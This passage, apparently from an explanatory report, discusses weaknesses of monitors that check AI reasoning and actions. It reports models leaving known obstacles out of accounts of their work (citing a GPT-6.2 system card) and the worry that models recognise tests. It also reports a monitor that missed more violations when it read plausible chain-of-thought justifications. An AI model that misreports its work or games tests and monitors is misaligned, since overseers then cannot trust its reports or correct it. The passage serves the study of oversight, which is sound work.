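A monitor of this kind checks for reasoning or actions that seem wrong. It is most vulnerable to misreports that conceal a bad basis, since the text then shows no sign of a problem. It is also poorly suited to finding deviant decisions, because both the reasoning and the action can look correct, as when the line-counting assistant refunds a customer who qualifies.

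OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) suggests that deployed models, too, can differ in how fully they report their work even when their conduct is similar. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. These omissions concern the state of the work rather than the basis of a decision, so they aren't quite misreports in the sense used for refunds. Mowshowitz doubts that the similar scores are good news, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

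More text doesn't always help a monitor, either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked another's records for violations. The monitor missed a larger share of violations when it read the full chain of thought and the actions than when it read only the actions. It may have accepted plausible justifications in the chains, but OpenAI's account of the test gives neither a cause nor the number of records. Exame also mentions experiments in which reading the chain helped a monitor find problems it had missed when it read only the actions. A developer would therefore have to compare monitoring with and without the chain on its own models before assuming that the chain helps.
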